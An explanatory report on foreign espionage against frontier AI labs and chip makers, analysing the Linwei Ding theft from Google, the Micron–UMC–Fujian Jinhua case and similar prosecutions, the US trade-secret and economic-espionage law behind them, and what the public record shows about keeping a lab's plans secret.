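# Foreign espionage against frontier AI companies and chip firms: the public cases and what they imply for keeping a lab's plans secret

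## What an AI lab has to hide, and how spying on it becomes public

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They and the firms that design and make advanced chips hold knowledge that other governments want, and prosecutors, officials and the companies have described a long series of attempts to take it. Most of those attempts targeted technology, but some of a lab's plans could matter more to a foreign government than any file. If a lab, alone or with its own government, planned a step that would shift the balance of power between states, could it keep the plan secret from a rival state until it acted?

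Suppose a US lab and the US government agree to use the lab's next model, as soon as it finishes training, to break into and disable the computers on which China trains its own models. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of how AI might develop, predicts that China will fear this kind of sabotage. If the Chinese government learned of the plan a month early, it could take its data centres off the internet or strike first, but it could do much less if it learned on the day.

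### Four kinds of secret

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they are enough to run a copy of it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), put the size of frontier models in the terabytes. The leading US labs do not publish the sizes of their best models, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) recorded 2.8 trillion parameters and a download of 1.56 terabytes. Copying that file out over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 35 hours, which gives a monitoring system time to detect the transfer, though the file would also fit on a pocket-sized drive. A lab can largely confine weights to its servers, because most staff need to use the model but not to read the whole file. Even so, Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at a leading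 US lab could work with the weights in their daily research at the end of 2024.

Research know-how is harder to confine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines it as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It exists in code, documents and chat messages, on laptops and in researchers' memories, often in several of these at once. It can run to tens of thousands of lines of code or fit in a few sentences. Experts consulted for the study thought that even the attention mechanism, the idea behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Dean compares one kilobyte of important secrets a month with two terabytes of weights, which is about two billion times as much data, though Dean gives the ratio as a million. Dean also estimated that about 1,000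 employees had broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

The value of the know-how depends on who gets it. Between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab using methods a year out of date would need nearly three times as much computing power to get the same performance. A thief who steals a newer method still needs chips, data and engineers to use it. A thief who steals a model's weights needs far less, only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

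Hardware designs are the specifications of chips and of the machines built around them. Google kept its designs on the company network and gave access only to employees whose jobs required it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of the engineer Linwei Ding. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 confidential files in Ding's personal account, covering chip designs and the software that runs them, which is more detail than anyone could memorize. Many people hold some part of a design, however, because a company that designs chips usually has to share a good deal with the manufacturer. To use a stolen design, a thief also needs access to a factory that can make the hardware.

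Strategic intentions are what a lab's leaders plan to do and when, rather than what their technology can do. The sabotage plan above can be stated in one sentence. At first, only a few executives and officials would know a plan like that, but it would then appear in board papers, messages and the notes of whoever had to prepare it. There is no published count of how many people at a lab know its most sensitive plans. A handful might make the decision, but lawyers, security staff and assistants soon learn of it, so dozens seems a reasonable guess for any plan that needs preparation.

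A plan is easy to pass on in conversation, and the recipient needs no chips or engineers to act on it. But it is harder to verify than stolen weights, which a rival can test by running them. The plan may be out of date or may have been false from the start. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include deliberate misinformation among the defences for a lab that faces a capable foreign intelligence service. The lab plants a false detail and watches where it surfaces.

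### The channels of collection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an adversary could obtain a lab's know-how. Most of the public cases fall into five broader channels.

An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access. A foreign service can bribe or blackmail someone who already works there, or help its own candidate get hired. An insider can also act alone and look for a buyer later. Intrusion means unauthorised entry into an organisation's computer systems from outside, for instance through a software flaw or a supplier. Either channel can reach all four kinds of secret if someone has written them down, and an insider can also pass on unwritten secrets they know.

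Intrusions often begin with phishing, in which an attacker sends messages under a false identity to get a password or plant malicious software. An attacker seeking a lab's strategic intentions can also target people outside the lab, because officials, lawyers and policy researchers who correspond with its leaders may hold the same information on less secure devices.

Personal relationships are the least technical channel. The RAND list includes seduction, front operations, in which a spy poses as a legitimate business, and elicitation, which means drawing information out of people in conversation without their noticing the purpose. This channel suits secrets that can be told in a sentence, but it is nearly useless for stealing model weights, except as a way to recruit someone to copy them.

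The last channel is the lab's own public service. Anyone with an account can ask a model questions, and a competitor can train another model on the answers to give it some of the first model's abilities, a technique called distillation. This doesn't give the competitor the original weights or reveal what the lab's leaders intend.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gathered the views of 20 specialists through a workshop in May 2025, and the participants ranked human intelligence (collecting information through people) as the most serious threat. They also thought an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could use social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) or former employees. Dean suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain important research secrets. These are informed judgements about what would work, and nobody has counted how often such methods have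 been tried.

### Theft and espionage in US law

Two federal crimes matter most for the prosecutions in this field, and both concern trade secrets, which are information that has economic value because its owner keeps it confidential. One is trade-secret theft, under section 1832 of Title 18 of the federal code. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014), the thief must intend to use the secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner, including the thief, and must intend or know that the theft will harm the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.

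Economic espionage, under section 1831, requires a different state of mind. The U.S. Code's *§1831. Economic espionage* (2021) applies to a person who takes a trade secret "intending or knowing that the offense will benefit any foreign government", or a foreign government's instrumentality or agent. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, a page from an archived manual for prosecutors, an instrumentality can be a company or institution that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. A state-owned chipmaker could therefore qualify, while a private start-up ordinarily would not. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, the model jury instruction *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* lists this intent or knowledge first among the elements that the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt. The maximum penalties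 for each count are 15 years and $5 million for economic espionage, and ten years and $250,000 for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Section 1831 requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign state. Judge Vince Chhabria held in an early order in the Ding case that the statute does not require a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors can therefore win an economic espionage case in which no intelligence service took part, but can lose one in which a foreign state did benefit if they cannot prove the defendant's intent or knowledge. In August 2026, Chhabria let Ding's seven theft convictions stand but threw out the seven for economic espionage because that proof was lacking. The name of the offence is therefore a poor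 guide to the strength of the evidence that a state was involved.

These laws are poorly suited to protecting strategic intentions. A plan to disable a foreign data centre is not obviously related to a product or service, and its value is not mainly economic. Someone who heard about the plan over dinner and passed it on might have committed another crime, particularly if the government had classified it, but probably not trade-secret theft. Trade-secret prosecutions will therefore provide little evidence of how well labs keep their plans secret.

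### Four grades of evidence

Attribution is the judgement of who was behind an operation, together with the evidence for it. Public attributions range from jury verdicts to rumours, so a fixed scale makes the cases easier to compare.

| Grade | Basis for the claim | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tested in court | A verdict after trial, or a guilty plea | An appeal can reverse it, and the charge may not cover the state's role at all |
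| Attributed by a named company or agency | A public statement, indictment or sanction from an organisation that puts its name to it | The evidence often stays secret, and the accuser may gain from the accusation |
| Reported from anonymous officials | A news outlet's account of what unnamed people told its reporters | Readers cannot judge what the source knew, or why the source talked |
| Suspected | Circumstance or inference | Nobody answers for the claim |

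Each grade applies to a single claim, and one case can contain several claims. The finding that Ding stole trade secrets was tested in court, though he is appealing. Prosecutors also argued in court that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, but the judge thought they had not proved it. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, which it could do without convincing a jury.

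An indictment stays in the second grade until a trial or a plea, and many never get further. In July 2026, the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against a group of related Chinese steel companies a few days into the trial, before a verdict, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. Prosecutors had accused the companies of stealing the chemical company DuPont's secrets for making titanium dioxide.

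### What the public record leaves out

A spying operation becomes public only if someone notices it and someone then decides to disclose it. The real rates of both are unknown, but if victims noticed one operation in four and half of those were disclosed, the public would learn of one in eight.

Copying a file is much easier to detect than revealing a plan in conversation, because copying leaves a log entry that an investigator can read months later. Google found most of Ding's uploads this way, but only after it learned, according to the indictment, that he had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing. The public record would therefore contain many stolen documents and few leaked plans no matter how often plans leaked.

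Public cases probably over-represent clumsy thieves too. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that he meant to help a foreign government. By contrast, RAND included a few advanced methods in its 2024 list without public evidence that states had used them, because several experts testified that they had.

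Victims who notice the spying have reasons to keep quiet. Disclosure alarms customers and investors, and it reveals to the attacker what the company has found. A trial may force the company to describe the secret it wants to protect. Some companies also sell to the country they would have to accuse. Intelligence agencies hesitate to name a culprit because doing so can reveal how they know.

Cases also become public for other reasons. A lab that wants tighter export controls on a foreign competitor gains from accusing it. Prosecutors also find more cases when they look harder. Adams and Brown note that the US Departments of Justice and Commerce launched a Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023 to combat illegal exports of sensitive technology. A rise in cases after that date need not mean a rise in spying. Much of the public record comes from US courts, agencies and companies,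 so it is a poor source on what American intelligence services collect from Chinese labs.

Time to detection is the interval between the first theft or entry and the victim's discovery of it. It is known only for operations that somebody discovered. An operation that has run unnoticed for eight years is not in the average, so the true intervals are probably longer than the known ones. Estimates of how many cases are missing rely on analogy. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the roughly 1,000 people with privileged access at the leading US lab, or five people, were leaking to the other side, and defends the rate by comparing it with the spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. The public cases neither confirm that figure nor rule it out.

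## The Google engineer Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a mid-level software engineer at Google, is probably the best-documented insider at a company that trains frontier AI models, because prosecutors showed a jury his file logs, travel dates and private messages. Google discovered what he had done nineteen months after he first uploaded confidential files. By then he had founded a company in China and resigned.

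### From the first upload to the search of his house

Ding was born in China, moved to California at 23 and worked for two chip-design firms before Google hired him in 2019. He wrote software that helped GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most companies use to train AI models) run efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the machines and the software that ran them.

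Ding was looking for work in China well before he copied anything. According to The Wire China, a news outlet that covers Chinese business, he began writing to a recruiter in August 2020, and the recruiter later put him in touch with six Chinese companies. One of them thought he had too little experience in GPU development. In April 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up that then worked on data privacy. They spoke in May.

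On 21 May 2022 Ding uploaded 129 files from his work laptop to a personal account. About three weeks later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, he began receiving emails about an offer to become Rongshu's chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. He accepted. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents, close to half of the eventual total.

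Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, helping Rongshu look for investors. He never told Google about the company. Several large investment firms turned the project down, one because the pitch had too little technical detail. Ding left Rongshu in late April and made the last upload of the series on 2 May 2023.

By the end of that month he had started a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that funds start-ups in return for a stake. Prosecutors alleged that he listed as a reference a Google vice-president he had never met, with an email address Ding had created himself. MiraclePlus agreed to take 7% of Zhisuan on 20 November 2023, and four days later Ding presented the company to investors in Beijing. That week he also sent a Zhisuan chat group a document with a plan to copy Google's computing platform ("we just need to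 replicate and upgrade it") and then build a version suited to China.

On 2 December, while still in China, Ding uploaded another 66 files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed within six days. Some of the files contained information about employees, so Google's security staff suspected that he meant to change jobs and recruit his colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video call on 8 December. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed an affidavit stating that he had permanently deleted any non-public Google information in his possession, and did not mention the earlier uploads. The investigator closed the case. That same day, at Ding's request, an intern scanned his badge at his office in California for the third time that week to make it look as if he were there.

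Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He also downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. On about 29 December, someone outside Google, who has never been publicly identified, told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Google cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads. Ding came to the office on a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from his laptop before the company could lock it. FBI agents searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

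Detection therefore came 587 days after the first upload and 241 days after the last upload of the main series. If the tip had come ten days later, Ding would have been in Beijing.

### What Google's monitoring missed

To convict someone of stealing a trade secret, prosecutors must show that the owner took reasonable measures to protect it, so the indictment contains a fairly full list of Google's. The company had guards, cameras and badge-controlled doors, and it closed some floors to most staff. Only recognised devices could join its network, and employees had to log in with a password and a second proof of identity. Software logged file transfers, including those to outside storage services. A database combined badge scans with network logins and could raise an alert if an employee's badge and account were used in different places. Google also limited what staff could reach on the network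 while they travelled in China.

The file monitoring failed because Ding copied the contents of Google's documents into another program before uploading them. A member of Google's security team explained at the trial that the copies lost the labels, such as the author's identity and the original folder, that the monitoring software used to recognise sensitive material. The volume of activity was another difficulty, since the software that tracks uploads and downloads records about six million events a day, according to The Wire China, or about two billion over the 346 days of Ding's main series of uploads. If each of his 1,255 documents produced one event, they made up about one in 1.7 million events. Still, a rule that counted how many files each employee sent to a personal account, whatever their labels, might have caught the 129 he uploaded on the first day.

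Google's location check did not flag Ding in December 2023, when his laptop was connecting from China while his badge was opening doors in California. Prosecutors gave almost exactly this example of what would set off an alert. The intern testified that employees often scanned badges for one another after the company told them to return to the office in 2023, so such mismatches may have been common enough to ignore. The limits on access from China also did not stop Ding from uploading the 66 files while he was there.

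Google probably made its most avoidable mistake on 8 December, when it accepted a signed statement from Ding and closed the case. The investigator knew that Ding had moved company files to a personal account, and Google already held the records of his earlier activity. When its staff searched those records three weeks later, they quickly found the rest. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work against insiders had been "horrific".

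Ding's lawyers also cited weaknesses in Google's security. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports their argument that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that the company labelled its confidential material incoherently. This seems to conflict with the indictment, in which prosecutors described access to the trade secrets as restricted to employees whose work required it, though the defence may have been counting documents that were not among the alleged secrets. The jury still convicted Ding, and the law requires only reasonable protection, which can fail.

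### What the stolen documents would give a rival

Much of the material concerned the TPU, or tensor processing unit, a chip that Google designs for AI. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs and rents the chips to other companies, including Anthropic. Modern models are too large for one chip, so engineers connect thousands of chips and split the work among them, a technique called clustering. The software that assigns the work matters as much as the chips, since a badly managed cluster leaves expensive hardware idle.

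Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. The right-hand column below is an inference from their descriptions.

| Category | Contents | What a rival would need to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. TPU chip | Instruction sets and detailed specifications for the chip's four main components | A chip-design team and access to an advanced factory |
| 2. TPU systems | Design, performance and operation of the chips, the machines that hold them and the wider system | Its own AI chips, or a plan to make some |
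| 3. TPU software | Design of the programs that manage TPUs and divide work among them | Engineers who could adapt the design to other chips |
| 4. GPU systems | Design, performance and operation of Google's custom GPU machines | A supply of GPUs |
| 5. GPU software | Design of the programs that connect GPUs and divide work among them | A supply of GPUs and experienced programmers |
| 6. SmartNIC chip | Specifications for a component of Google's network card, which moves data quickly between machines | A chip-design team and access to a factory |
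| 7. SmartNIC software | Design of the networking programs that run with the card | Comparable network hardware |

The GPU documents would have been the most useful ones to Ding's own start-up. In early 2023 he and Yuan had discussed buying Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips to build a supercomputer that could train a large language model, and Zhisuan later proposed to sell cluster-management software. Neither plan required making chips. A large Chinese company with its own AI chips could have used the TPU designs better. Some of the blueprints were also commercially sensitive within the United States because, according to Reuters, they were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

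The prosecution and defence disagreed about how much time the documents would save. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding could "skip huge parts of the design process" and undercut a decade of Google's work. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, examined the 105 documents at issue and found it very implausible that anyone could use them to replicate the system or even parts of it. A complete copy does seem unlikely, because so much of such a system depends on code, suppliers and the experience of the people who run it. But an experienced team can save months by learning which of several designs worked, even if it copies none of them. Nobody at the trial could identify a product built from the files, so there is no direct measure of their value to a competitor.

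The seven categories cover hardware and software. They include no model weights, and no plans by Google's leaders about what to build, when to release it or how to deal with governments. A rival could use detailed designs for a future chip to estimate how much computing power Google expected to have in a few years, but not to learn what Google meant to do with it.

### Why the totals differ

News reports and official statements give the size of the theft as more than 1,000 files, more than 2,000 pages, 14,000 pages or 105 documents. These figures are compatible because they measure different things.

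The largest count covers everything Ding uploaded between May 2022 and May 2023, which prosecutors put at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The indictment's "more than 1,000" files refers to the same collection. Prosecutors identified 105 of those documents as trade secrets and grouped them into the seven categories. The Wire China puts the number of pages alleged to contain trade secrets at 2,425, which the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* evidently rounds to "more than two thousand pages".

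About 8% of the documents, and 17% of the pages, were alleged trade secrets. Much of the rest was still confidential. The 66 files that Google noticed in December 2023 are a separate group, which went to a different account. Ding had uploaded 55 of the 105 alleged secrets by the end of July 2022, so a system that caught him within three months would still have been too late for about half of them.

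### The evidence that Ding meant to help China

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced that indictment with a 14-count one, which charged him with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets. To convict him of espionage, they had to prove that he intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled.

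Their evidence came mostly from Zhisuan's papers. On 17 November 2023 Ding circulated slides that cited a national AI plan from China's State Council, the country's chief administrative authority, and rules for generative AI issued by seven government agencies. In December he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai that aims to attract people with foreign research experience, and wrote that his product would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" at an international level. An internal memo of 14 December described plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

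Ding had also been meeting possible state partners. In early November he told MiraclePlus's founder that the Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was willing to invest 10 million yuan alongside the programme. His slides in Beijing listed Lingang as a prospective customer, along with the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon, a China Mobile research institute and a think tank under the industry ministry. The Justice Department argued that he intended to benefit two state-controlled entities by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

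Most of this would look ordinary in a Chinese start-up's sales material. Founders cite government policy when raising money, and a company that sells supercomputing has good reason to approach state-owned buyers. The talent programme application is stronger evidence, because Ding described a benefit to China in his own words. But applicants to such a programme have reason to claim such benefits whatever their motives.

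Ding's lawyers argued that he had been a bad employee but had committed no crime. They described him as a habitual note-taker who had kept records of his work, and even of a self-help book, since he joined Google. They also argued that the documents were neither secret nor valuable enough to count as trade secrets. Bloomberg Government reported that one of his lawyers, Grant Fondo, told the jury Ding had not used the files, passed them on or looked for a buyer. Prosecutors did not show that he had sent the files to anyone, or that he had opened them after uploading them.

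In December 2023, Ding signed a false affidavit, moved the files to his own computer and deleted the copies on his work laptop. This conduct is hard to reconcile with the innocent explanation. It suggests that he knew he should not have the documents and wanted to keep them anyway, but it is much weaker evidence of whom he hoped to benefit.

### The verdict and the acquittal

The jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation. Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI and said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

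Judge Vince Chhabria had doubted that part of the case before the trial. In April 2025, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if another country had been involved. Two months later he let the espionage charges go to trial but called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit China rather than himself, Law360 reported. After the trial, however, he rejected Ding's complaint that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, and in June 2026 he denied Ding a new trial.

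The weakness in the economic espionage case was timing. Theft is economic espionage only if the thief has the required intent or knowledge when he commits it. All 14 counts in the indictment cover a period that ended on 17 April 2023, but the earliest document it cites as proof of intent to benefit China is the slide deck of 17 November, seven months later. At trial, prosecutors produced evidence of contact with state bodies from about September, which still left a gap of about five months.

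They tried to close it in two ways. One was to argue that, because Ding sought state partners in the autumn, a jury could infer he had planned to do so from the start. Chhabria called this "too great a leap" at a hearing in May 2026. The sequence of events supports that view, because when Ding began copying files he was negotiating with Rongshu, a private start-up, and Zhisuan did not yet exist.

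The prosecutors' other argument relied on the December 2023 download, when Ding was certainly in touch with state entities. If moving the files to his own computer was itself a theft, the intent and the act would coincide. Chhabria doubted that a person could steal the same documents twice. He also told prosecutors that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed this "with a few sentences" at the trial. The indictment also accused Ding of possessing stolen secrets, and he still had them in December, but prosecutors had given those charges the same April end date.

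On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (order quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

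This last point seems easier to challenge than the timing. A company that sells a supercomputer to a state-owned buyer normally knows that the buyer will benefit, and the statute covers knowledge as well as intent. Ding took the files before he made his plans for state customers. If he had made the plans first, his wish to be paid might not have been a defense.

### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

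On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum for each of the seven remaining counts was ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as well as a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000.

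Ding has appealed his theft conviction, and the Justice Department has appealed his acquittal on the espionage charges. Because the jury had found Ding guilty of espionage, an appeals court that disagreed with Chhabria could restore those convictions without another trial. The court would have to decide whether a rational jury could have found the required intent from the evidence at trial.

On 19 October, before the outcome was known, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the company that runs MiraclePlus and on three investment partnerships linked to it. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreign persons who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government had first used the law eight months earlier, against a Russian national and two companies, according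 to the law firm King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer invest in the five Chinese entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

That ban probably matters more to MiraclePlus, which invests in many start-ups, than to Zhisuan, which had two full-time employees in late 2023. The State Department said it included MiraclePlus because it had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. Its inclusion is a little awkward for the government, whose own prosecutors had alleged that Ding deceived the programme with a false reference.

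The sanctions add little evidence about the Chinese state's role. The department accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in or benefiting from the theft, an accusation that does not require alleging government involvement. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen trade secrets.

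### An insider without a proven sponsor

Unless the appeals court reverses the theft convictions, the case shows that a mid-level engineer could use the access his job gave him to take 14,000 pages from a company with extensive monitoring. Someone who copied the same files the same way, but stopped in May 2023 and never pitched a company to investors, might still be undetected.

The case proves much less about the Chinese state. Ding found Rongshu through a recruiter, Rongshu had investment from the private payments company Ant Group, and MiraclePlus is a venture capital firm. State bodies appear in the evidence only after the main theft was over, as customers, investors and sponsors of a talent programme. One named official, Rozhavsky, claimed that Ding acted on behalf of China's government, but prosecutors showed the jury no supporting instruction or payment from a Chinese official. A competent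 intelligence service would try to leave no such evidence, so its absence doesn't rule out a hidden role. Still, Ding's wish to run his own company explains nearly everything he did. The evidence supports at most the conclusion that government money and customers gave him a reason to orient his company toward the government. Even a successful appeal by the Justice Department would not change this much, because a conviction for economic espionage doesn't require a foreign government's involvement.

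A short exchange of messages from August 2022 may be the most relevant evidence for a lab that wants to keep a plan secret. Yuan asked Ding whether he knew Google's internal document library and could tell Rongshu's software team about it at a meeting the following week. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. He was still employed at Google when he travelled to Beijing that autumn. If he briefed the team there, Google's logs would not show what he said.

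## Employees who took secrets from chip companies

Ding's distinction between documents and knowledge has mattered to chip companies for much longer than to AI labs, because a competitor that wants a chip company's methods usually needs its engineers as well as its files. Prosecutors in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have described how employees took secrets from Micron, Samsung, ASML, NXP, Google and TSMC. The Micron case is the only one of these in which a state-owned company stood trial as the beneficiary, and the judge acquitted it.

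| Victim | Secrets | Method | Time to detection | Beneficiary | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Design and production data for memory chips | Downloads before changing jobs | At most about 2½ years | UMC and, allegedly, Fujian Jinhua | Tested in court: UMC pleaded guilty, Jinhua won acquittal |
| Samsung | Hundreds of steps of a memory-chip process | Handwritten notes and help from insiders | Possibly 7 years or more | CXMT | Tested in court for one ex-manager, otherwise attributed by prosecutors |
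| ASML and NXP | Files for setting up chip production lines | Copying from company servers | Probably 4 years or more | A person in Russia | Tested in court, except the alleged link to Russian intelligence |
| Google and others | Security designs for phone processors | A messaging platform and photographs of screens | Start unknown; Google noticed in August 2023 | Unclear | Attributed by prosecutors |
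| TSMC | Data on its 2-nanometre process | Phone photographs of laptop screens | About 23 months | A Japanese supplier's Taiwan subsidiary | Tested in court |

### Why a rival needs the engineers

A factory makes a memory chip in hundreds of steps, laying thin films on a silicon wafer, printing patterns on them and etching material away. Each step has a recipe of settings, such as temperature, pressure and time. The factory's profits depend largely on its yield, the share of finished chips that work. If a process has 500 steps and an error at any one of them ruins the chip, about 61% of chips work when each step goes right 99.9% of the time, but fewer than one in 100 work when each goes right 99% of the time. Real errors are less uniform, but a rival that has the right steps in the right order can still make almost no working chips.

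Engineers close that gap partly with tacit know-how, which is skill they cannot fully write down. They learn which setting to change when a batch fails and how machines of the same model behave differently. A stolen recipe lists the settings that worked on the owner's machines. The thief's machines will probably need slightly different ones, and someone who has tuned such a process before can find them much faster.

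Hiring is a main route for chip secrets, and most hiring is legal. An employer can forbid departing staff to take files, but can hardly stop them from remembering that the company spent two years on a material that never worked. A new employer who learns this saves those two years. Prosecutors can usually bring a case only if the engineer also took something recognisable, such as a folder of documents, so court records probably overstate the importance of files relative to people.

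Some job candidates bring documents from their previous employer. TIPLO's *Former Nanya engineer sentenced to 22 months in prison*, a law firm's note on a Taiwanese case, describes how Lee, an engineer at the memory maker Nanya, took screenshots of slides about the company's 20-nanometre process, then downloaded and printed them. He also had job interviews with a Chinese chip company. Lee told the court he had copied the slides for self-improvement.

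### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

The Micron case concerned DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory of most computers. When US prosecutors brought the case in 2018, Micron was the only US-based company that made DRAM, and it held 20 to 25% of a world market worth nearly $50 billion. China had only recently acquired any DRAM technology. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage*, the Chinese government had made DRAM a national priority. Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company founded with government money in February 2016, existed solely to develop and make it.

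Jinhua's partner was UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, or maker of chips to other companies' designs. UMC made logic chips, which process data, and had no experience making DRAM. It hired people with that experience from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary. The subsidiary's president, Stephen Chen, resigned in July 2015 and joined UMC almost immediately. Chen negotiated an agreement for Jinhua to fund UMC's development of DRAM technology that both companies could use. He also recruited many former colleagues. Two of them, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, brought Micron's secrets with them. Prosecutors alleged that Wang downloaded more than 900 confidential files before he left and kept them on USB drives or in personal cloud storage.

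UMC's IT department then found Micron's material on Ho's work computer. In response, Chen approved two laptops that were not connected to the company's network, so that staff could use the material without IT noticing. UMC later admitted this, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. Wang used one of the files to adjust UMC's design rules, which set the minimum size and spacing of a chip's parts. When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide notes, USB drives, a phone and a laptop. The investigators recovered only one of the two disconnected laptops.

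Taiwanese prosecutors charged Ho and Wang in 2017, according to *Engineers found guilty of stealing Micron secrets for China*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by Air Freight News. So the theft came to light within about two and a half years of Chen leaving Micron.

In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty in the United States to one count of trade-secret theft. It paid $60 million, then the second-largest fine in an American criminal trade-secret case, and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua. President Trump had told the United Nations a year earlier that the designs were worth up to $8.7 billion, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). The fine was less than 1% of that figure. Jeffrey Rosen, then deputy attorney general, said UMC had stolen the secrets "to enable China to achieve a strategic priority". UMC admitted only ordinary trade-secret theft, so its plea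 doesn't establish that purpose.

Judge Maxine Chesney tried Jinhua without a jury on charges of economic espionage and of conspiracy to commit economic espionage and theft. On 27 February 2024 she found it not guilty. She concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. She ruled orally, and her one-page written order does not include her reasoning.

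The Chinese state owned Jinhua, so a benefit to the state was easier to argue than in the case against Ding, where prosecutors proved the theft but not the intent. The case against Jinhua failed because prosecutors could not prove that the company had taken part in the theft. UMC had confessed only to its own conduct. Jinhua might have paid for DRAM technology without knowing that some of it was stolen, or it might have known and left too little evidence.

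Chen, Ho and Wang, the people most likely to know, stayed away from the American proceedings, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China, as Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case* explains. There was some circumstantial evidence against Jinhua. Chen became its president in the same month as the Taiwanese raids, and in 2020 a court in Taiwan found that Ho had been on the payrolls of UMC and Jinhua at the same time.

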